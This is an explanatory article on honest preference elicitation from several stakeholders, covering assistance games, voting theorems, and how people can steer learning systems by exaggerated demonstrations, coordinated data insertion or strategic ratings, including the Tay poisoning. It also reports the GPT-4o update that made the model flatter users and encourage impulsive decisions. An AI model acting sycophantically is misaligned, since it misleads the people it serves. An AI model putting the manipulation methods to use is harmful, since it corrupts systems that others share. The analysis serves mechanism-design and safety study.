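# Incentive-Compatible Preference Elicitation from Several Stakeholders

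## What does it mean to elicit preferences honestly from several people?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want so that a person or system can act on it. When one system acts for several people who want different things, each of them may do better by misstating their wishes. Economists call a method incentive-compatible if being honest is in each person's interest. They developed the idea largely for auctions and elections. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train machines on the choices, demonstrations and stated preferences of many people.

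Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chi share a machine that must pick one of three options, x, y or z. Each person attaches a utility to each option, a number for how much they value it:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chi | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Option x is narrowly the best for the group. The machine has no access to the table, so it collects three numbers from each person, adds them up for each option and picks the option with the largest total. If everyone answers honestly, it picks x and Chi gets 0.3. But if Chi pretends to value only z and reports (0, 0, 1), the totals become 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4, so the machine picks z and Chi gets 0.65. Ana drops from 0.5 to 0.1, Ben stays at 0.3, and the group as a whole loses 0.05.

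### One person and one machine

With a single user this problem disappears. The usual model is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and learns more by watching the human. Because the reward is shared, a human who lowers the robot's reward by misleading it lowers their own by the same amount. If Chi were the machine's only user, Chi would report that z is best and get 0.65, and any report that led the machine to choose another option would leave Chi worse off.

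An honest demonstration need not be literal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who wants some mix of paperclips and staples, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1, and in the best equilibrium makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The demonstration misstates the person's immediate first choice, but it is teaching rather than deceit because it leads the robot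 to do more of what the person wants.

This game is hard to play well even though the person and the assistant share a goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who play it over many rounds and must develop a shared code through their actions alone. In the long run, their algorithms earn about 63 per cent of the reward that the best pair of policies would earn, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player has in mind. The obstacles in both cases are computation and coordination, since neither party has a motive to lie.

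### Several people and one machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in passing that their game could be extended to a robot that serves a group with competing objectives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* in July 2020, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed the theory in a second paper that December. In a multi-principal assistance game, one machine acts for several people, each with their own reward function, which the machine doesn't know at the start. The machine tries to maximise some aggregate of everyone's rewards, while each person tries to maximise their own.

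The problem comes entirely from that difference in aims. Given the table, the machine would prefer x to z by 0.05, while Chi prefers z to x by 0.35. If all three people had Chi's utilities, the sum would be three times Chi's own utility, and Chi would have no more reason to mislead the machine than a single user has.

The aggregate that the machine maximises is called social welfare. Here it means the sum of all stakeholders' utilities, or their average, which ranks the options in the same order. An egalitarian machine would instead maximise the utility of the worst-off person. In the example it would also pick x, which gives nobody less than 0.3. But changing the aggregate does not remove the temptation to misreport. If Chi reports (0, 0, 1) to the egalitarian machine, both x and y appear to leave Chi with nothing, and the machine switches to z.

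Adding utilities across people also requires a common scale, since otherwise anyone could dominate the total by claiming to value their favourite at a million. In their July paper, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, as the rows of the table do. This is a substantial assumption, because if Chi cared twice as much about every option as the table shows, z would total 1.7 against 1.4 for x, and the machine would be wrong to choose x.

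### Mechanisms and degrees of honesty

A stakeholder is a person whose preferences the system should serve and who supplies information about those preferences. Papers on the subject also use the terms principal, human or labeler. In practice, different people can fill these two roles. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that researchers have recruited evaluators through services such as Mechanical Turk, and the people who answer there need not be the people the system will affect.

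A report is whatever a stakeholder gives the system as evidence of their preferences, such as a stated value, a vote, a comparison or a demonstration. Chi's honest report to the adding machine is (0.3, 0.05, 0.65). A mechanism is the announced rule that turns everyone's reports into a decision, and into payments if there are any. Two examples are "add up the numbers and pick the largest total" and "do whatever Ana likes best".

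A mechanism is strategyproof if honest reporting is at least as good for each person as any other report, whatever the others do. Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. To put it in symbols, let f(r, s) be the option that the machine picks when person i reports r and the others report s, and let u be person i's true utilities. Strategyproofness requires

u(f(u, s)) ≥ u(f(r, s))

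for every person, every u, every r and every s. The adding rule fails this test, because Chi gains 0.35 by lying when Ana and Ben are honest, and one such case is enough. "Do whatever Ana likes best" passes: Ana can do no better than name the true favourite, and nothing that Ben or Chi reports makes any difference. It is also a poor way to serve three people, and Gibbard's theorem makes it hard to do much better once there are three options and people may hold any preferences at all.

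The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked with a weaker property than strategyproofness. A mechanism is straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, even if that strategy is dishonest. Suppose a mechanism picks whichever option Ana rates lowest. Ana's best strategy is always to give her favorite option the lowest rating, so the mechanism is straightforward, but it is not strategyproof because that rating is dishonest.

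The adding rule is not even straightforward, because no single report gets Chi the best available result whatever the others do. When Ana and Ben are honest, Chi can make z win by putting everything on it. But if Ana and Ben together put 0.6 on x, 1.4 on y and nothing on z, then z cannot win, and Chi's best move is to put everything on x to keep y from winning. Chi therefore has to guess what the others will report.

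Exact strategyproofness is a demanding requirement, so designers often settle for approximate strategyproofness, which means that no one can gain more than a small stated amount, usually written ε, by misreporting. Suppose the machine runs the adding rule with probability 1/20 and otherwise picks an option at random, with equal chances. Since each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, no one can gain more than 0.05 on average by lying. But the group loses most of the benefit of the adding rule. With honest reports, its expected total is 1.005, barely above the 1.0 it would get if the machine always picked at random.

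The perverse machine is easy to repair. If it reverses Ana's ratings before using them, honesty becomes her best strategy. The revelation principle generalises this trick. For any mechanism, and any equilibrium of the game people play under it (a set of strategies from which no one gains by departing alone), there is a mechanism that asks people for their private information and produces the same outcomes when everyone answers truthfully. A designer looking for the best achievable result therefore needs to search only among truthful mechanisms.

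The revelation principle does not guarantee that people will play the truthful equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every environment only for a designer who assumes that people will play whichever equilibrium the designer likes best. In Whitmeyer's simplest case, two people each want to lie exactly when the other does, so both lying is as stable as both telling the truth.

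The principle can fail where some misreports are impossible, according to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021). A similar difficulty arises when misreports take resources to produce, as demonstrations often do. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) shows that a more general form of the principle, which the economist Roger Myerson introduced in 1982, still applies in this case.

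### What the machine sees

In practice, few people state their preferences as a row of numbers. The simplest alternative is a bandit, a repeated choice among fixed options, or "arms", each with its own reward. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues studied in July 2020, people already know what every arm is worth to them. The machine observes which arm a person pulls but not the reward that person gets. If Chi pulls z, that suggests z is Chi's favourite, but it doesn't show how Chi ranks x and y.

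A Markov decision process models decisions over several steps. It has states, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The standard example is a robot navigating a grid of squares. Learning from demonstration means inferring what people want, or how to act, by watching them act in such a setting. Inverse reinforcement learning is the version that infers a reward function.

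Developers of language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the basic version, people compare pairs of a model's answers, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts those comparisons, and they then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common assumption about the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person with rewards r prefers answer a to answer b with probability

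exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

If x, y and z were three answers with the rewards in the table, Chi would prefer z to x about 59 per cent of the time.

Most results from these models need only four symbols. N is the number of people, M the number of options and T the number of rounds, so the example has N = 3 and M = 3. The demonstration weight, β, is how much a person values the direct results of their own demonstration relative to the machine's later action. If a person demonstrates option a and the machine then picks b, that person receives β·u(a) + u(b). If Ana demonstrates y instead of x, she immediately loses 0.1β, which she may or may not recover through the machine's choice. When β is zero, a demonstration, like a vote, affects a person's payoff only through the machine's choice.

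The original papers use these letters differently. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues use β in this sense, but their M is an upper bound on rewards. In their July 2020 paper, they put a weight α on the demonstration and 1 − α on the machine's action, and use β for how reliably people choose their best option.

### Lies, mistakes and sabotage

Someone misreports strategically when they depart from their honest report because they expect a better outcome. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other raters to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the score they want. Because this behaviour has a motive, a different mechanism may be able to remove the incentive to misreport.

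A labeler who makes an honest mistake has no such motive. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Chi will choose x over z about 41 times in 100 without lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines honesty in terms of probabilities. A labeler is honest if their comparisons follow the probabilities given by their true reward function, and strategic if they answer as though they had a different reward function. Judging single answers instead would make it hard to tell a lie from a labeler's attempt to correct a mistake.

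Some errors are systematic. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* mentions doctors whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire, and a person who prefers healthier food but keeps eating the crisps within reach. Better models of how people choose can help with such errors, but they will not stop Chi from reporting (0, 0, 1). Careless answers, like those of students who give every classmate's work 80 per cent to avoid reading it, come from a lack of effort and need a different remedy.

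Some people want to spoil the result and have no stake in which option wins. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) distinguishes the strategic agent, who misreports to shift a price in their own favour, from the malicious one, who may report anything to disrupt learning. Strategyproofness doesn't protect against the malicious agent, because it guarantees only that someone who cares about the outcome never does worse by being honest. Ordinary stakeholders can also have no stake in a particular question. In a majority vote between x and z, Ben gets 0.3 either way, so he loses nothing by voting on a whim.

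*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) points out that when people behave strategically, everyone may have a reason to shade their report. Methods designed to tolerate sabotage usually assume that only a small fraction of the data is bad, and that assumption does not hold here. Averaging the reports is close to the worst case. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that with averaging, all but at most one of the players exaggerate as far as the rules allow in every equilibrium without randomised strategies.

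Real incidents can be hard to classify. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and in less than 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its tweets. In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues interpret this apparent sabotage as partly strategic. They describe the pranksters as users who wanted offensive entertainment and exaggerated that preference by sending many extreme messages to influence the bot. They argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where a profane message has consequences for its writer. They did not test this, but it fits their interpretation, since such consequences could deter people who had something to gain.

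## How can one person steer a system that learns from everyone's demonstrations?

Chi manipulated the adding machine by reporting false numbers. A machine that learns from demonstrations doesn't use reported numbers, but people can still manipulate it by acting as though they wanted something else. How much influence this gives them depends on how the machine combines the demonstrations, and one of the most popular methods in effect takes an average.

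### From demonstrations to an average

The method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). It describes behaviour by a few measurable quantities called features. For a household robot, one feature might be the time it spends in the kitchen and another the number of doors it opens. A feature count is the total of a feature over a whole trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

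Write φ(τ) for the list of feature counts of a trajectory τ, and ω for a list of weights, one per feature. The method assumes that a trajectory's reward is ω·φ(τ), which is each count times its weight, added up. It also assumes that a person with these weights will demonstrate τ with probability

P(τ | ω) = exp(ω·φ(τ)) / Z(ω),

where Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories. People are thus more likely to show better trajectories, but they sometimes make mistakes.

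The machine sees the trajectories and looks for the weights that make them most probable. If N people each give one trajectory, the simplest approach is to pool them all and fit a single set of weights. The logarithm of the pool's probability is

L(ω) = ω·φ(τ₁) + … + ω·φ(τ_N) − N log Z(ω).

This function is concave, so it peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of log Z(ω) is the expected feature count under the model: differentiating Z multiplies each exponential by that trajectory's counts, and dividing by Z turns the exponentials into probabilities. Setting the slope of L to zero therefore gives

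E[φ(τ)] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N.

In words, the expected feature counts of the learned policy equal the average of the demonstrators' counts.

This guarantee is useful when there is a single demonstrator. Many different weights may fit the same behaviour, but Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why the machine needn't find the true ones. Since reward is linear in the counts, a policy that matches the demonstrator's counts earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Gleave and Toyer also warn that the formula above favours risky actions when outcomes depend partly on chance. A "causal" version corrects this, but it keeps the matching condition and therefore the weakness described below.

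Pooling also makes sense when several people share a goal and differ only in skill or by chance. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) describes learning from taxi drivers who were better or worse at finding passengers. When people want different things, the average is a compromise, and each person has a reason to try to shift it toward what they want.

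### Exaggerating by the right amount

Suppose that only Ana and Ben train the household robot, and the only feature is the share of the day it spends in the kitchen. Ben demonstrates 0.2, but Ana wants 0.6. If she demonstrates 0.6, the robot averages the two demonstrations and gets 0.4. If she demonstrates 1.0 instead, the average is 0.6, which is what she wants.

To bring the average of N people's demonstrations to her target, Ana should show N times her target minus the sum of what everyone else shows. She may not be able to, because the most she can show is 1.0. If her target is 0.6 and nine others each show 0.2, she would need to show 4.2. Showing 1.0 moves the average to 0.28, compared with 0.24 if she honestly showed 0.6. Each demonstration counts for only 1/N of the average, so Ana's influence shrinks as the group grows.

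Ben can exaggerate too. Under the equilibrium formula that Li and colleagues derive for averaging, Ben shows 0 and Ana shows 1, so the robot spends half the day in the kitchen. Ana is still closer to her target than if both had been honest, and Ben is further from his. The demonstrations are also nearly useless as evidence of their targets, because any two people with targets on either side of 0.5 would show 0 and 1. They don't need to know each other's targets to get there because, as Li and colleagues point out, people can reach the equilibrium by taking turns, each adjusting to what the others last did.

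When both targets lie on the same side of 0.5, one person may demonstrate a value on the other side. If Ben wanted 0.8 and Ana 0.6, Ben would show 1.0, and Ana would show 0.2 to bring the average down to 0.6. Anyone who took her demonstration as her true preference would wrongly conclude that she wanted the robot out of the kitchen.

### Computing the best demonstration

With several features, the same subtraction applies to all of them at once. In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues worked out the general case. Let μ be the feature counts of the policy that person i would like the machine to follow. The ideal demonstration has the counts

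N·μ − (the sum of φ(τ_j) over everyone else).

Usually no path through the environment has exactly these counts, so the person solves a least-squares problem to find the demonstration whose counts are closest in squared distance.

Checking every path is infeasible, because a grid with four possible moves and 40 steps has more than 10²⁴ sequences of moves. Solving for probabilities instead of paths avoids this problem. For each square, move and time step, let ρ be the probability that the person is on that square and makes that move at that step. A grid of 30 squares needs only 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 such numbers. The feature counts are weighted sums of these numbers. The rules of movement are also linear, since the probability of being on a square must equal the total probability of having just moved there. Standard algorithms minimise a squared distance under linear constraints in polynomial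 time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The solution is a randomised plan, so any single path drawn from it may miss the target by a little.

Fickinger and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty offers no protection against manipulation here, although some researchers have hoped it might protect voting. Their solver found its answers very quickly. The need for information is a more serious obstacle, because a manipulator must know which features the machine uses and what everyone else's counts add up to, though not who contributed what.

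### When exaggeration doesn't pay

The least-squares calculation assumes that Ana wants the machine to hit particular feature counts, such as 0.6 of the day, but the learning method assumes that her reward is linear in the counts. If her reward is linear and the machine follows the policy it has fitted, she gains nothing by exaggerating. Her payoff is the average of what all the demonstrations are worth to her, and she controls only her own, so she should show the trajectory she likes best. Her expected payoff is the same as if the machine picked one demonstrator at random and copied them.

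The temptation returns if the machine treats the fitted weights as a goal and picks whatever scores highest. Go back to the options x, y and z, treat each as a feature, and let a demonstration be a single choice. If everyone is honest, Ana shows x, Ben shows y and Chi shows z, and the three options get equal weights. Here is what Ana can expect:

| | Ana shows x (honest) | Ana shows y |
|---|---|---|
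| The machine follows the fitted policy | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| The machine picks the top option, breaking ties at random | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Under the second rule, Ana's switch gives y two demonstrations out of three, so y wins outright. She gains about 0.07, while the group's expected total falls from 1.0 to 0.85.

### The gridworld experiment

In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues tested a machine of this second kind. Two simulated people each gave it one 40-step trajectory on a 5-by-6 grid whose squares had three features. The machine pooled the trajectories, inferred one set of weights by the maximum-entropy method, and followed the best policy for those weights.

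The second person always had the weights (0.9, 1, 0), so they valued the first two features almost equally and the third not at all. A solver searched for this person's best demonstration, balancing the reward they collected while demonstrating against how close the pooled counts came to their target. It did this for two different partners, who both demonstrated honestly.

When the partner had weights (1, 0, 0), the second person did best by demonstrating honestly, but when the partner had weights (0, 0, 1), the solver found a better demonstration than the honest one. This is probably because the (1, 0, 0) partner pulls the machine towards a feature worth 0.9 to the second person, nearly as much as their favourite, so there is little to correct. The (0, 0, 1) partner pulls it towards squares worth nothing to the second person.

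The second person had the same preferences in both runs, but their best demonstration depended on who else was teaching. This counterexample shows that the mechanism isn't straightforward in Gibbard's sense, but it gives little indication of how common or large the gains from strategic demonstration are. The solver was also a heuristic that used feature counts to approximate the machine's final behavior, so the path it found was only an approximate best response.

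The simulation gave the manipulator other advantages. The manipulator knew the partner's trajectory and the learning method exactly and supplied half of all the data, and the partner never retaliated. A person teaching a machine alongside thousands of strangers would have none of these advantages, and might never think of trying to manipulate it. The incentive also weakens when a misleading demonstration hurts the demonstrator enough, as the December paper found in a similar gridworld.

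### Tay: extreme inputs and numerous inputs

News reports from 2016 support Fickinger and colleagues' outline of what happened to Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. According to Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, Microsoft unveiled Tay on 23 March 2016 and its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days later. The BBC's report *Tay* (2016) blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and confirmed that Microsoft had switched the bot off within 24 hours.

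Fickinger and colleagues point to the pranksters' taste for offensive entertainment and to a conflict between Microsoft, which mainly wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, and Tay's users, who mainly wanted to be entertained. They also distinguish between two methods the pranksters used, sending extremely racist messages and sending an extremely large number of messages.

In the averaging formula, an extreme message corresponds to Ana demonstrating 1.0 when she wants 0.6. Sending many messages raises her share of the data, which helps her even if every demonstration is honest. Suppose again that nine other people show 0.2 each. One honest demonstration from Ana brings the average to 0.24, and ten bring it to 0.41. If she also exaggerates, showing 0.96 ten times, the average is exactly 0.6.

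Fickinger and colleagues concentrate on extreme inputs, which an incentive to be honest can curb. If one person submits many inputs, the system needs another remedy, such as giving each person equal weight however often they contribute. This works only if the machine can tell one person with ten accounts from ten people.

Tay is an imperfect example of either route because users could also tell the bot to repeat their words, as the technology site Neowin reported. Some of the most hateful tweets were such repetitions, which required no learning, so they are not evidence that anyone had changed what Tay learned.

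People can also coordinate to supply large numbers of similar demonstrations. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with an industry-scale model that suggests songs to add to playlists. Altering one playlist in the training data had little effect, but inserting the same song into many playlists made the model recommend it more often. Researchers call such coordination algorithmic collective action. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups acting at once with different aims, and derives bounds on how far each can shift a classifier.

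### Ratings and deployed models

Developers of language models now learn from their users' reactions, and in bulk those reactions can steer a model that many people share. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

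Meta measured such an effect directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji, and then trained language models partly on its predictions. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts became 9.7 per cent more frequent when this signal had a small weight and 28 per cent when it had a larger one. The training also lowered scores for helpfulness and safety and, when pushed too far, produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

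Only about one message in a thousand received a heart reaction, and Han and colleagues raised the proportion to one in ten in the training data. The few people who react therefore have influence far out of proportion to their number. Han and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is sometimes adversarial, but they left such examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage.

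The shifts at OpenAI and Meta came from the combined reactions of ordinary users, and neither company attributes them to strategic ratings. The evidence about lone users comes from a laboratory study, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which found that one user's ratings could change small open-weight models in a simulated training pipeline. The study did not test commercial systems.

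Some developers have also shortened the delay between a user's reaction and its effect on the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes releasing a retrained model as often as every five hours. Cursor infers rewards from how users respond, such as whether they keep the model's edits or send a dissatisfied follow-up, and tests each new version before release. Faster updates could let a manipulator see sooner whether an attempt had worked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from a user's next message. The method largely ignores irrelevant replies, but on its own it cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an adversarial one.

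## Can any decision rule make honesty everyone's best choice?

Adding up reported values and averaging demonstrations both reward exaggeration. A simple vote prevents exaggeration because each person names only one option, but people can still gain by naming an option that isn't their favorite.

Suppose the machine uses plurality voting. Each person votes for one option at no cost, the option with the most votes wins, and the machine breaks ties at random. Honest votes tie three ways, just as the single-choice demonstrations did, and Ana again gains while the group loses if she switches from x to y. She gets 0.4 instead of an expected 1/3. The machine's record is also wrong, since it now shows nobody in favour of x, the best option for the group. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, count this loss of information as one of the drawbacks of strategic voting.

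Ben and Chi have no such opportunity. When a person's utilities add up to 1, a three-way tie is worth 1/3 to them, so abandoning their favourite helps them only if their second choice is worth more than 1/3. Ana's second choice is worth 0.4 to her, while Ben's and Chi's are worth 0.3 to them. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the second choice is worth more than 1/3 in one third of all the ways to divide a unit of utility among three options.

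A fixed order for breaking ties doesn't solve the problem. If z wins every tie, an honest vote gets Ana only 0.1, so she gains 0.3 by switching to y. If y wins every tie, Chi gains 0.25 by voting for x. If x wins every tie, none of the three can gain, but only because of the preferences they happen to have. If Ben had liked z slightly more than x, he would have voted for z. A machine without information about people's preferences can't choose its tie-breaking order to suit them.

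### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that many other rules share plurality's fault. Their theorem covers rules that take each person's ranking of the options and pick a single winner without using chance. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule is either manipulable, meaning that someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

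The number of options that can win matters, not the number on the ballot. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, list all strategyproof rules. In each, either one person picks from a fixed shortlist, possibly of one option, or exactly two options can win and moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose.

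The proof is short for two people. Suppose Ana and Ben can each rank x, y and z in any order, without ties, and that the rule is strategyproof and allows each option to win.

1. *A winner keeps winning if everything a person ranked below it stays below it.* Suppose x wins, Ana changes her ballot in this way, and y wins instead. If her old ballot was honest, she must not have gained, so y was below x on it. Then y is below x on the new ballot too. But someone whose honest ranking is the new ballot could now get x instead of y by submitting the old one, which strategyproofness forbids.

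2. *An option can't win if both people prefer the same alternative.* If both put x first, x wins: some pair of ballots makes x win, and by step 1 it still wins after both people move it to the top and rearrange the rest. Now suppose z won although both people preferred y to z. They could move y to the top without changing what lies below z, so z would still win, even though both now put y first.

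3. *One person can always secure some option.* Let Ana submit x, y, z and Ben submit y, x, z, in order of preference. Both prefer x to z, so z can't win. Say x wins; if y wins, swap the two people's roles. Now let Ben submit y, z, x. Option z still can't win, because both prefer y, and if y won, Ben would have gained by lying about x. So x wins although Ben ranks it last. Nothing lies below x on his ballot, so by step 1 no other ballot of his can stop it. Therefore x wins whenever Ana puts it first.

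4. *That person can secure every option.* Step 3 works for any two options: if Ana puts one first and Ben the other, either she can always secure hers or he can always secure his. Since Ana can always secure x, Ben can't always secure y or z, or some ballots would need two winners. Applying step 3 to Ana's y and Ben's z therefore shows that Ana can always secure y. Swapping y and z shows that she can always secure z. Ana is a dictator.

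The last step requires the third option. With only x and y, the rule "pick x unless both people prefer y" is strategyproof and has no dictator, since either person can secure x. The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) also begin with two people, and induction on the number of people extends the result to larger groups.

Redesigning the ballot doesn't help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general result about game forms. A game form specifies a set of possible actions for each person and a rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome, but not anyone's utilities. By the revelation principle, any game form that always gave people a best action could be turned into a strategyproof ranking rule. The theorem therefore also covers deterministic mechanisms that use sliders, essays or demonstrations.

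### Rules that use chance

Plurality with random tie-breaking lies outside that theorem because it sometimes produces a lottery. Gibbard dealt with lotteries for rankings in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) and for any finite set of actions in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978). He proved that if everyone has a best action whatever their utilities, the game form must be a probability mixture of two simple types, which he called unilateral and duple.

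In a unilateral rule, only one person can affect the outcome, but that person doesn't necessarily get their favourite. A rule might let Ana choose between y for certain and a coin toss between x and z. She values y at 0.4 and the coin toss at 0.3, so she takes y. In a duple rule, only two fixed options can ever win, as in a majority vote between x and y that leaves out z. In a probability mixture, the machine picks one of these rules by a lottery whose odds don't depend on anyone's report, and then applies it.

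One of Gibbard's examples of a strategyproof rule is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the running example, x beats y and y beats z, each by two votes to one. Ben is indifferent between x and z, so suppose a coin toss decides between them. The group's expected total is then about 1.008, barely more than the 1.0 expected from picking an option at random. Drawing one person's ballot and following it is also strategyproof. Gibbard called these examples unattractive, and his theorem shows that every other strategyproof rule resembles them.

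Plurality with random tie-breaking is not such a mixture. It can't contain a duple rule for x and y, because z would then sometimes lose even if all three people voted for it. It also can't contain a unilateral rule controlled by Ana. If Ben and Chi both vote for y, y always wins, and if they both vote for z, z always wins, whatever Ana votes. A rule that ignores Ben and Chi can't produce both results. The same reasoning excludes the other pairs and the other people, so no rules remain that the mixture could contain. It also excludes every other rule that always picks an option that more than half of the people put first.

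The 1977 theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. Without that assumption, other strategyproof rules exist. For instance, Ben could choose first, and Ana could then choose among the options he likes equally. Gibbard didn't think this helped much, since such a rule is still a dictatorship whenever Ben has no ties.

### From ballots to demonstrations

Because the 1978 theorem doesn't require rankings, Fickinger and colleagues could apply it to learning from demonstration. Each person's trajectory serves as a ballot, the learning algorithm is the game form, and the trajectory the machine then follows is the outcome. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many trajectories, as the theorem requires. When a demonstration consists of a single choice, this is ordinary voting.

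It follows that a learner can give every demonstrator a best strategy only if it is a lottery over duple and unilateral learners. A duple learner only ever follows one of two fixed trajectories, however many the environment allows, and a unilateral learner ignores everyone but one person. This result covers every learning algorithm, including those not yet invented, while the exploit against maximum-entropy learning works on only one family. But the result doesn't show how often people could gain from a misleading demonstration, or by how much.

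Fickinger and colleagues state the result for "versatile" trajectories. A trajectory is versatile if it is a dominant strategy for some utilities and remains one after any sufficiently small change to them. Suppose a robot goes to the kitchen if Ana shows it the kitchen, goes to the garden if she shows it the garden, and tosses a coin to choose between them if she hesitates at the door. Hesitating is best for her only if she values the two places exactly equally, so it isn't versatile. The theorem doesn't restrict how a learner responds to non-versatile demonstrations, but this exception matters little because hardly anyone would have a reason to give them.

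The argument also holds only if demonstrations carry little direct reward. In Gibbard's setting, people care only about the outcome and may value the possible outcomes in any way. If Ana also cares about her own demonstration, the outcome for her is a pair made up of what she did and what the machine does. Her preferences over such pairs are restricted, because the same utilities apply to both parts. If she likes x best when the machine chooses it, she also likes it best when she demonstrates it.

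For this reason, Fickinger and colleagues limited their July 2020 version to cases where people put a sufficiently small weight on the demonstration itself. A small direct reward from the demonstration doesn't remove the temptation to be dishonest. In the plurality example, with a demonstration weight of β = 0.1, Ana loses 0.01 by demonstrating y but gains about 0.067 from the machine's choice.

### What each way out gives up

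A designer who wants honest reports without a dictator has to drop one of the assumptions behind these results.

| Way out | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| Restricted preferences | People may rank the options in any way |
| Payments | People may value outcomes in any way: an outcome now includes a payment, and everyone prefers to pay less |
| Costly reports | A report affects the person who gives it only through the machine's decision |
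| Approximate honesty | Nobody can gain anything at all by misreporting |
| Manipulation that is hard to compute | People can work out which report is best for them |

The best-known restriction on preferences assumes that the options lie along a line and that people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Picking the median favourite is then strategyproof. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that a designer can't make people's preferences fit this pattern, and that rejecting ballots that don't fit just forces some people to misreport. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that the restriction suits robots, since a person doing a real task may value several very different outcomes. They also leave out payments between the system and its users.

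Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row leaves the theorem's conclusion intact. Profitable lies still exist, and the designer hopes nobody will find them.

### Is manipulation too hard to compute?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a rule could be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie took too long. They imagined a manipulator who knows everyone else's ballot and tries to work out whether she can cast one that makes a particular option win.

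For many familiar voting rules, a stakeholder can quickly find out whether any ballot would make her chosen option win. She ranks that option first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without overtaking her choice. If no remaining option fits, no ballot will work. This procedure works against plurality and the Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher each person ranks it. Maximum-entropy learning is also easy to manipulate, as the polynomial-time exploit showed.

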